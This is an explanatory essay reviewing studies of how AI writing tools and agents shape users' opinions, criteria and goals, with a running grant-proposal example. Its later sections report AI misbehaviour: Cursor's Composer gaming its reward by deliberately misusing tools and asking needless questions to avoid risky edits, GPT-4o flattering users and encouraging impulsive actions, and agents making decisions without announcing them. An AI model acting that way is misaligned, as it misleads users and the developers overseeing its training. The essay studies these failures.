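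The changes were smaller when the model was given more of the writer's input. Across the 20 impressions that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.2 points when the model was given only the writer's rating and 9.8 when it was given the reasons. The average fell to 5.9 when the model was told to "improve" the writer's full paragraph and 4.5 when it was told to "rewrite" it. Röttger and colleagues cite a related finding from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) that models alter the meaning of a text even when told to correct only its grammar.

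The same could happen to the grant proposal. Suppose the ecologist writes that her pilot data "suggest" more bees in uncut hedgerows, and the system changes "suggest" to "show". She finds the new sentence clearer and leaves it. A system that learns from edits records a success, but a reviewer now thinks she is claiming more than she meant to. In the earlier calculation, this is an unnoticed fault and adds nothing to the edit cost.

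However, the experiment does not show how often that happens in grant proposals. The participants wrote about assigned topics, and nothing important depended on the result. Someone applying for two years of funding would probably check more carefully. But the participants were told to edit until the text reflected their opinion, a more explicit instruction than anything a writing tool normally displays, and they still left 77% of the paragraphs untouched.

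### Warnings, instructions and selection

Röttger and colleagues tested with 669 new writers whether the earlier writers had not known that AI could exaggerate their views. Some of the new writers saw a warning before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. Depending on the group, the warning mentioned changes that earlier writers had disliked (seeming more extreme and less open to other views), changes they had liked (seeming clearer and more relevant), or both. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited or which version they preferred.

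With about 500 paragraphs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a change of five percentage points. The result rules out a large effect of this kind of warning, but it is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference for AI text. A person can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still fail to notice it in a particular paragraph. A warning that highlighted the sentence in which "suggest" became "show" would be a better test.

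The researchers next tried to change the text itself, with 769 more writers. Each writer gave an opinion on three proposals and received one ordinary AI paragraph and one from each of two modified systems, in random order. All the models worked from the writer's list of reasons, because that input had produced the most exaggeration in the main study. The ordinary paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did.

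The first modified system had an extra 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, with the explanation that AI tends to make people sound more extreme and that most writers dislike this. The exaggeration was then 6.2 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.08).

The second system generated several paragraphs and selected one, using two reward models trained on the ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place the AI paragraph on the scale from 0 to 100. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers would place the paragraph the writer would have written. If these predictions are A and H, the system calculated

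δ = |A − 50| − |H − 50|

and selected the paragraph with the lowest penalty w × |δ|. The weight w was 0.688 when the AI paragraph seemed more extreme than the writer's own and 0.448 otherwise. The difference reflects how many writers had objected to each kind of error.

Suppose H is 70, which is 20 points from the middle of the scale. A candidate at 78 is 8 points too extreme and has a penalty of 5.5. A candidate at 59 is 11 points too moderate but has a penalty of 4.9, so the system ranks it higher. The formula also measures only how strong an opinion seems, not which side it is on, so a candidate at 30, which argues the opposite case just as strongly, has a penalty of zero. A model that has the writer's reasons will rarely write such a paragraph, but a developer who wanted to preserve meaning in general would need a better measure.

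Selection cut the exaggeration by more than half, to 3.4 points. It probably worked inconsistently for individual writers, since the two predictions were off by an average of 6 and 9 points on test data. It also reduced how often writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own, from 58.9% of cases for the ordinary AI paragraph to 48.8% for the selected one.

The likely reason is that writers who seem more extreme also tend to seem more confident and clearer, so selecting against one of these qualities weakens the others. The boosts to confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%. A developer who compared the two systems by how often users kept the text would choose the one that misrepresented them more. Users may have preferred that system's text because it was clearer, which is a reasonable thing to want, rather than because they enjoy sounding extreme.

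### Whether the AI version said it better

A more favourable explanation of the main result is that the AI version conveyed the writer's opinion better. Writing about politics is hard, and a hurried paragraph may understate what its author thinks, so readers may have seen a stronger view in the AI version because the writer really held one. When writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph, 52% said one reason was that it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. These cases make up a third of the 4,503 choices writers made between the two versions.

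The main comparison cannot settle the question, because it measures distance from the writer's own paragraph rather than from the writer's opinion. In the invented example below, two writers each have an AI paragraph that seems 8 points more extreme than the one they wrote.

| | Writer's own rating | Where readers place the writer's paragraph | Where readers place the AI paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
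| Writer A | 85 | 72 | 80 |
| Writer B | 70 | 69 | 77 |

The AI version reduces readers' error about A's real opinion from 13 points to 5, but increases their error about B's from 1 point to 7. Both cases count equally as distortion.

The writers had also answered questions about themselves, so Röttger and colleagues could compare readers' impressions with those answers. They report that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate overall, though it may have made them more accurate for a minority of writers. The writers' answers are also an imperfect standard, because two similar people may rate themselves differently, one at 70 and the other at 80.

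The experiment with selection is open to both interpretations. Its target was a prediction of how readers would see the writer's own paragraph. If that paragraph understated the opinion, selection brought the understatement back, and writers were right to like the result less. Using the writer's rating as the target would have avoided this problem.

It is also unclear how strongly writers objected to the changes in their own paragraphs. They said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme, but it is harder to notice this in a text one has just approved than to object to it in general. Researchers could test this directly by showing each writer where readers had placed both paragraphs and asking which placement was closer to the writer's actual view. If writers like A chose the AI version and writers like B switched back to their own, that would mean writers like B had first chosen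 the AI version because they failed to notice the change. If writers like B kept the AI version, that would suggest they were deliberately giving up accuracy for style.

Writers might even benefit from such a trade. In a follow-up, 802 readers each received 20 pence per paragraph and could send some of it to the writer. They were told that the money they sent would triple and that the writer could return a share. They sent 1.56 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. The advantage was 2.49 pence when the AI version differed greatly from the writer's own and 0.58 pence when it differed little. In another follow-up with 7,996 readers, the AI paragraphs that differed most moved opinions 2.87 points further than the human versions, while those that differed least had no significant advantage.

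Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself makes AI text more effective. But the differences may also be largest where the writer's own paragraph was weakest, and almost any competent rewrite would help there. Either way, reviewers might trust the ecologist more after reading the version that overstates her evidence. Outsiders would then judge her proposal to be better even though it was less faithful to her goal.

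### Opinions that move during co-writing

Editing an AI draft can also change the writer's opinion, which this section has so far treated as fixed while the text moved away from it. The readers in the last experiment changed their minds after a single paragraph, and a writer who edits an AI draft of her own opinion reads it too.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reported the experiment that started this line of research. People wrote about whether social media is good for society while an assistant suggested text that favoured one side. Both their texts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards leaned towards the assistant's side. The researchers decided which side the assistant took, so people's existing views cannot explain the difference between the groups.

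*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), which Jakesch co-authored, examined how such shifts happen. It combines interviews with 19 people about writing with AI and an analysis of how ideas and opinions developed in 1,291 co-writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions became a central part of the work, which left people less room to think of ideas and put them into words. The writers did not notice the influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the final text.

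That feeling comes from confusing two questions. A person reviewing a suggestion asks whether she can accept it, but on an empty page she would ask what she wants to say. Many different sentences could be acceptable, and the assistant chooses which of them she sees. If it suggests opening the proposal with the decline of bees, the ecologist may find that acceptable and never think of the opening she would have written about farmers. Being able to edit protects her from sentences she dislikes, but it does much less to recover the ones she would have thought of herself.

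Interviews are good evidence that people felt in control, but poor evidence of actual control because people can be influenced without noticing. Detecting such influence requires an experiment with assigned sides, so the earlier study remains important.

### Standards that change during grading

People usually hold political opinions before they open a writing tool, but they may not yet have the standards by which they will judge a draft. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for a change in someone's standards caused by seeing a system's outputs. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that best match those marks.

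Nine professionals who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. Their model had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. The professionals needed criteria to grade these lists, but grading helped them work out what their criteria were. Some went back and changed earlier grades.

The researchers saw two kinds of change, each in five of the nine participants. In one, people added a criterion after seeing a new type of bad output. In the other, they reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two participants began with the rule that every item on a list must be a proper noun, and marked down any list that broke it. After seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

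Participants also found questions in the outputs that nobody had considered, such as whether the list should include Nike if a tweet contains "#Nike". One participant thought it should, as long as the model dropped the symbol, while another wanted the model to leave the company out. A third, who was rethinking the rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

People's desire to be consistent could also hide a change of mind. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, only because they had marked similar outputs as bad earlier. A system that learned from those grades would have learned a standard the person no longer held.

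Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as new mistakes turn up, and to courts, which never finish working out what some rules mean. They found criteria drift even among experienced people working on a narrow task. The study was not designed to measure how common this drift is, and without a comparison group it cannot show how much the criteria would have changed through further thought alone.

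### Criteria written before and after

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recorded people's standards before and after they read models' answers. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had received help from such experts. Each participant read a request, such as one for advice on losing weight, and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. Participants then read answers from three models and spent about 15 minutes revising or adding criteria. The researchers had five language models do the same.

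After seeing the answers, people added or revised about as many criteria as they had written beforehand. Some of these changes were corrections. One dietitian added that an answer should not recommend the paleo diet or carb cycling, because one of the answers had done so. This was a latent preference, like the ecologist's flooded field, since she presumably disapproved of both all along and had not thought to forbid them.

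Other new criteria copied features of the answers. At first, neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote any criteria about visual formatting. After reading answers with headings and bullet points, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. The dietitians' criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand rose from none to an average of 4.2. After reading an answer that began with the verdict that a cereal was a poor choice, one dietitian decided that every answer should begin with its verdict.

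The criteria from experts, ordinary users and language models also became more alike. This may be simply because they had all read the same three texts, since the models' criteria also moved towards the features of the answers, even though a language model has no diet of its own to learn about. The agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that everyone was discovering what makes a good answer.

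Szymanski and colleagues themselves ask whether they saw real criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. They cannot tell from their design, because all participants in a field saw the same answers and nobody spent the extra 15 minutes revising criteria without seeing the answers.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) tested whether examples help people convey their standards to a model. Sixteen university students wrote instructions for moderating online comments, once in a plain editor and once in a system that generated difficult comments and suggested revisions. With the system, they wrote longer instructions (111 words against 81) and included examples more often. They then labelled 20 new comments themselves. The model's decisions matched these labels better when it followed the instructions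 written with the system, scoring 0.69 against 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms.

However, students gave the labels after working with the examples. If the examples had shifted their standards, the instructions and labels would both reflect the shift and still match. Lee and Kahng also ran a simulation that avoids this problem by using made-up moderators who followed fixed rules. Since these rules could not change, any improvement had to come from conveying them better. The model's accuracy rose from 41% to 52% after one round of difficult examples and reached 59% by the seventh. So examples can help express a standard that already exists, but the simulation cannot show how they affect one that is still forming.

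### Telling learning from anchoring

When the ecologist's standards change after she reads a draft, she may have learned something about what she wants. Or she may have become anchored, meaning her standards moved towards the draft only because it was the one she saw. Similarly, when the participants changed the rule about proper nouns, they may have realised that a list with one ordinary noun was still useful, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage.

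Comparing her standards before and after cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict a change. Varying what people read first can help, as in the earlier test of whether a goal is fixed. Researchers could ask dietitians to write criteria for a diet plan, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group reads plans written as bulleted lists, another reads the same advice in paragraphs, and the third spends the same time revising their criteria without reading any plans. Later, everyone reads both versions and revises their criteria again. The table gives invented results for the share of dietitians who require a list.

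| Stage | Lists first | Paragraphs first | No plans at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After the first stage | 60% | 25% | 30% |
| After reading both, if they learned | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After reading both, if the first version anchored them | 60% | 35% | 45% |

Judging by the third group, extra time could account for 10 of the 40 points the first group gained. The other 30 could still be learning, since people may need to see a list before they realise they want one. Only the final stage, by which point everyone has read the same material, can separate the explanations. If those who read paragraphs first come to want lists just as often, the order made no lasting difference. If the groups still differ, at least some people hold a standard that depends on what they saw first.

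Agreement at the end would not prove that the dietitians had learned, because they could all have become used to the same thing. The researchers could ask them again some weeks later. They could also check the standard against something other than opinion, such as whether patients understand and follow a plan better when it is a list. If they do, a dietitian who comes to prefer lists has learned something rather than just acquired a habit.

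The researchers could test the rule about proper nouns more simply by showing those two participants a better model whose lists contain only proper nouns. If the participants went back to requiring that every item be a proper noun, they had relaxed the rule to accommodate the weaker model. If they kept the relaxed rule, they probably decided that the stricter one had never mattered.

Outside an experiment, writers can keep a record that makes anchoring easier to spot. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output and later review the outputs slowly, noting errors and omissions, instead of giving quick scores. They have not yet tested this procedure. The ecologist could follow it by starting her dated list of aims before she reads the system's first draft. If she also noted which draft prompted each later addition, such as the advice for farmers,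 she could return to the list in round ten and ask whether she would want each addition if she had never read that draft.

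## What records of real collaboration show

The ecologist's dated list of aims only works if she remembers to update it. A program can build a similar list from the record of a conversation. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* presents CoTrace, which works out whether the user or the model introduced each requirement and what led up to it. The researchers applied it to conversations that people had for their own purposes, without assigned tasks or preferences. But nobody asked these people what they wanted, so the records don't show whether they got it.

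### Splitting a conversation into requirements

CoTrace treats a goal as an outcome, such as a grant proposal, plus a set of requirements that a reader can check with a yes or no, such as "fits on four pages". It counts only requirements that someone has stated, so it misses a latent preference like the flooded field until the ecologist mentions it. Language models do most of the work, in four steps:

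1. A model splits each message into single actions, such as requesting, suggesting or drafting. It links each action to an outcome and labels it as shaping the goal, executing it, or neither.
2. It lists the requirements for each outcome and notes who created, revised or deleted them.
3. It scores how much earlier actions influenced each requirement. An action that explicitly creates or changes the requirement scores 4 or 5. An action that only supplies the context for it has an indirect influence and scores 1 to 3.
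4. The program adds up the scores for each party and role.

As a formula, the contribution of party p in role ρ to requirement r is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where the sum runs over that party's actions a in that role, and I is the influence score.

Suppose the system drafts the paragraph for farmers in round six, and the ecologist then writes, "Make advice for farmers one of the aims." Her message scores 5, and the draft might score 3. But the model's instructions classify drafting as execution, so those 3 points would probably count towards executing the goal. The ecologist would then get all the credit for shaping an aim that she took from the system's draft. CoTrace's figures for goal-shaping can therefore understate how much a model's drafts steer the work.

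### Who added which requirements

The researchers analysed 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning from ShareChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Depending on the task, models accounted for 11–26% of the goal-shaping and 96–99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall objective, but contributed more to subgoals and most to individual requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than users. Many of the models' requirements were details, such as technical constraints and checks for correctness. In a proposal, for example, the ecologist might choose the topic while the model adds a requirement that the budget have a separate line for each field season.

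Users also added requirements in response to something the model had done. The researchers sorted a random sample of 30 such requirements by hand.

| What the model had done | Requirements the user then added |
|---|---|
| Delivered an artifact, such as a draft | 11 |
| Provided context or information | 6 |
| Invited the user to continue | 3 |
| Implied a preference | 2 |
| Stated a broad goal | 2 |
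| Laid out a plan | 1 |
| Unclear | 5 |

The paper counts 18 of the 30 (60%) as "artifact-triggered elaboration", a category that combines artifacts, context and plans. Only 11 of the 30 (37%) followed the delivery of an artifact, and the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%. Delivering an artifact was still the most common single trigger. This may be because people form goals while they work, but users may also have known a requirement all along and mentioned it only when a draft didn't meet it. The log would look the same in either case, and also under criteria drift.

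### Agents that decide without saying so

In a chat, the model works mainly through messages. An agent can also act directly, for example by searching the web or editing a shared document. The researchers compared the ShareChat conversations with records of people working with agents in Collaborative Gym, a research environment. The table shows the share of requirements that came from the model.

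| Task | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

The two collections came from different users and partly different models, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. To isolate its effect, the researchers ran simulations in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both user and assistant. Assistants introduced 42.9% of the requirements when they had to send a message before each tool use, and 24.5% when they could use tools without sending a message first. In the second case, most of their messages reported what they had already done.

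The researchers conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, but agents may make just as many decisions and announce fewer of them. CoTrace's instructions exclude the content of the work and one-off decisions from its list of requirements, so if an agent gives the proposal three aims instead of two without saying so, CoTrace doesn't record it. A low share for the agent could therefore mean that the ecologist stayed in control or that she never saw the decision.

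The assistant also shaped the goal more when simulated users expressed their wishes vaguely, with its share of requirements rising from 31% to 70%. The number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result (−0.002). The final work met 75.1% of the assistants' requirements and 62.7% of the users'. This gap is misleading because assistants fully carried out 35.3% of their requirements in the same turn they introduced them. Without those, the assistants' figure falls to 61.5%.

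### What users thought they had contributed

Ten students used a chatbot to plan a day in a city for visiting parents. They rated how much they and the chatbot had contributed on a scale from 1 to 5, then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation and rated again. Their ratings of their own contribution to carrying out the plan fell by 1.8 points on average. Ratings of who had shaped the goal changed much less on average, rising by 0.2 for themselves and falling by 0.4 for the chatbot, although individual ratings moved further in both directions.

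Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had helped them notice something new. One agreed with the final plan but realised that they "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The study had no comparison group that reread the conversation without the scores, so some participants may have shifted their judgements towards the scores they saw, as the researchers acknowledge. One participant objected that CoTrace gave them no credit for execution, although they had used the chatbot's plan as a template and chosen among its options. The same objection applies to any log, because logs record little of a user's reading, comparing and deciding.

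### How far to trust the labels

One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output and judged 92–97% of the items correct, but this check did not cover items the model had missed. The researchers also repeated parts of the analysis with models other than the main judge, GPT-5.2. The requirements Claude 4.5 Sonnet found overlapped with GPT-5.2's by 70%, but those Llama 3.1 8B found overlapped by only 28%. Llama traced 77% of requirements to the assistant and GPT-5.2 traced 37%, so the assistant's measured share depends heavily on which model is the judge.

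The broad pattern of users setting the direction and models adding detail held when the researchers randomly corrupted 30% of the labels. But random errors partly cancel out, unlike the errors of a judge that consistently favours one party. In the hand check of influence scores, the most common error was crediting the wrong party, such as when the judge credited a user with a requirement that the model had worked out from a broad request.

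The conversations are also not a random sample, because they come from people who shared their chats, and the researchers kept only those that looked like sustained collaboration. People may be less likely to share a conversation that went badly, and the selection would have excluded conversations that users abandoned after two messages. The logs also involve older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and today's models may do more to shape goals.

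### When an agent misreads an edit

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed professional designers working alongside an agent in Figma, a design program. The researchers set the tasks, but the designers could decide when to watch the agent, edit the design themselves or leave the agent alone. They saw each change as the agent made it and could work on the same page at the same time.

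In the first study, which had 10 designers, the agent could not distinguish their changes from its own. It sometimes misinterpreted or undid their edits, and designers who experienced this stopped intervening. They still had ideas about how to work with the agent, but saved them for the interview afterwards. In a log, their corrections would stop after the agent's mistake, and a system that learns from edits could interpret this as approval. Six designers also said that experience with other agents had made them reluctant to interrupt, so a system may receive few corrections because of how earlier systems behaved.

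Son and colleagues then built an agent called Cleo, which tracks who made each change and revises its plan when the user's actions conflict with it or suggest a new direction. Twelve other designers used Cleo for 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. The table shows what the designers did while Cleo was working. One turn could include several of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | Share of turns |
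|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69% |
| Edited or reused the work while the agent continued | 34% |
| Gave new instructions | 27% |
| Stopped the agent | 7% |

In 11% of turns, designers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task. They fixed the design themselves, told the agent what to change or stopped it, depending on what seemed easiest and whether they thought the agent could succeed. But designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do often kept watching even when they had a reason to step in, and those with more important work of their own left it alone. So when designers didn't step in, that was poor evidence that they liked what the agent was doing.

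Some designers copied the agent's unfinished work and developed the copy separately. If the ecologist copied the summary into another file and rewrote it there, the system's version would have an edit cost of zero, even though she would never send that version.

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) studied collaboration in conditions closer to everyday use. For a week, 14 teams wrote in a shared editor where AI agents made suggestions through comments. Teams could work on their own document or write an assigned essay. Agents running tasks added 376 comments, but teams accepted only 16 suggestions from comments that an agent had started, compared with 136 that answered a user's comment. Some users felt overwhelmed and ignored the agents' comments, so teams may never have carefully read many of the suggestions they didn't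 accept.

Response time could also mislead a system. People took about two minutes on average to accept an agent's suggestion when it answered their own comment, but about an hour when it answered a teammate's. A system that treated ten minutes of silence as a rejection would often be wrong when people work in teams.

### Preferences that a product stores

The teams could also create profiles listing each agent's expertise and skills, so that users didn't have to repeat what they wanted from an agent in every request. The system suggested entries when users asked for help. Users typed 71 entries themselves and accepted 79 suggestions, so more than half of the stored entries started as suggestions. A system that later treated every entry as the user's own statement would overestimate how much the user had told it.

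Users created a third of their agents in the last quarter of the writing, which suggests that some needs became clear only late in the work. They rarely changed a profile afterwards, and the logs contain only 11 updates, 10 of them by the agent's creator. Lehmann and colleagues found that most teams regarded an agent as belonging to its creator. If the ecologist had a co-author, the system would need to know whose preferences each profile recorded before applying them to the whole proposal.

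### Learning from accepted and rejected code

Some products use such reactions to train the model for everyone. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. According to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor's developers wanted fewer unwanted suggestions, which distract people. In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

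0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Because training requires reactions to the current model, Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other factors.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, since 0.79 × 1.28 is just over 1. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. On these figures, users were interrupted less often but accepted hardly any more code. The figures also don't measure whether the accepted code did what users wanted.

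A rule like the one in the example also hinders goals that form during the work. If only one user in five would accept a paragraph of advice for farmers, the system would never show it, even to a user who would value it highly.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe similar training for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which produces a new version as often as every five hours. They measure, among other things, whether the agent's edits stay in the code. This is more informative than whether users accept the edits at first, because users have had time to find faults. In a test with real users, this measure rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could itself have reduced complaints.

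Composer learned to gain reward without helping the user. The developers discarded examples in which it used a tool incorrectly, so it learned to misuse tools on purpose when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Under the rule for when to ask, a question had no downside for the model, though it did for the user. The developers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

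Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks better than simulated users do, because real users are trying to get something done. This is plausible when the fault is a broken tool or a pointless question, but less so when it is one that users don't notice.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

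An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on the main signal alone. If ratings make up 40% of the total, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery even though the main signal hasn't changed.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive reactions. The episode is strong evidence that approval in a short test can miss a serious fault, as the theory of optimising for approval predicts. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the fault, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls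 its explanation an early assessment.

Another change concerned ChatGPT's memory of its users. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general increase. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users come to regret a flattering reply, but not if they get used to it.

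### How often coding agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, reports in its summary that on the most complex work, Claude Code asks clarifying questions more than twice as often as people interrupt it. According to Darwin AI, a software vendor, 35% of Claude Code's stops offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% clarify a vague request. People interrupt to supply missing technical context 32% of the time and because they have enough help to continue alone 7% of the time, so an interruption is not always a complaint.

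These figures cannot show whether Claude Code asks often enough. That depends on how many wrong guesses it makes without asking, and a wrong guess that the user overlooks leads to neither a question nor an interruption.

CFA UK reports that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often. They seem to check fewer individual actions and step in when something looks wrong, although people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the product. When a user has switched on automatic approval, the approval of an action doesn't show whether she wanted it, so a developer should not train on it as if she had agreed.

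A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, too few to follow most people's goals through a project lasting several weeks. A company could learn more about those goals by asking a small sample of users, some weeks after a session, whether they still use the result and whether it is what they wanted.
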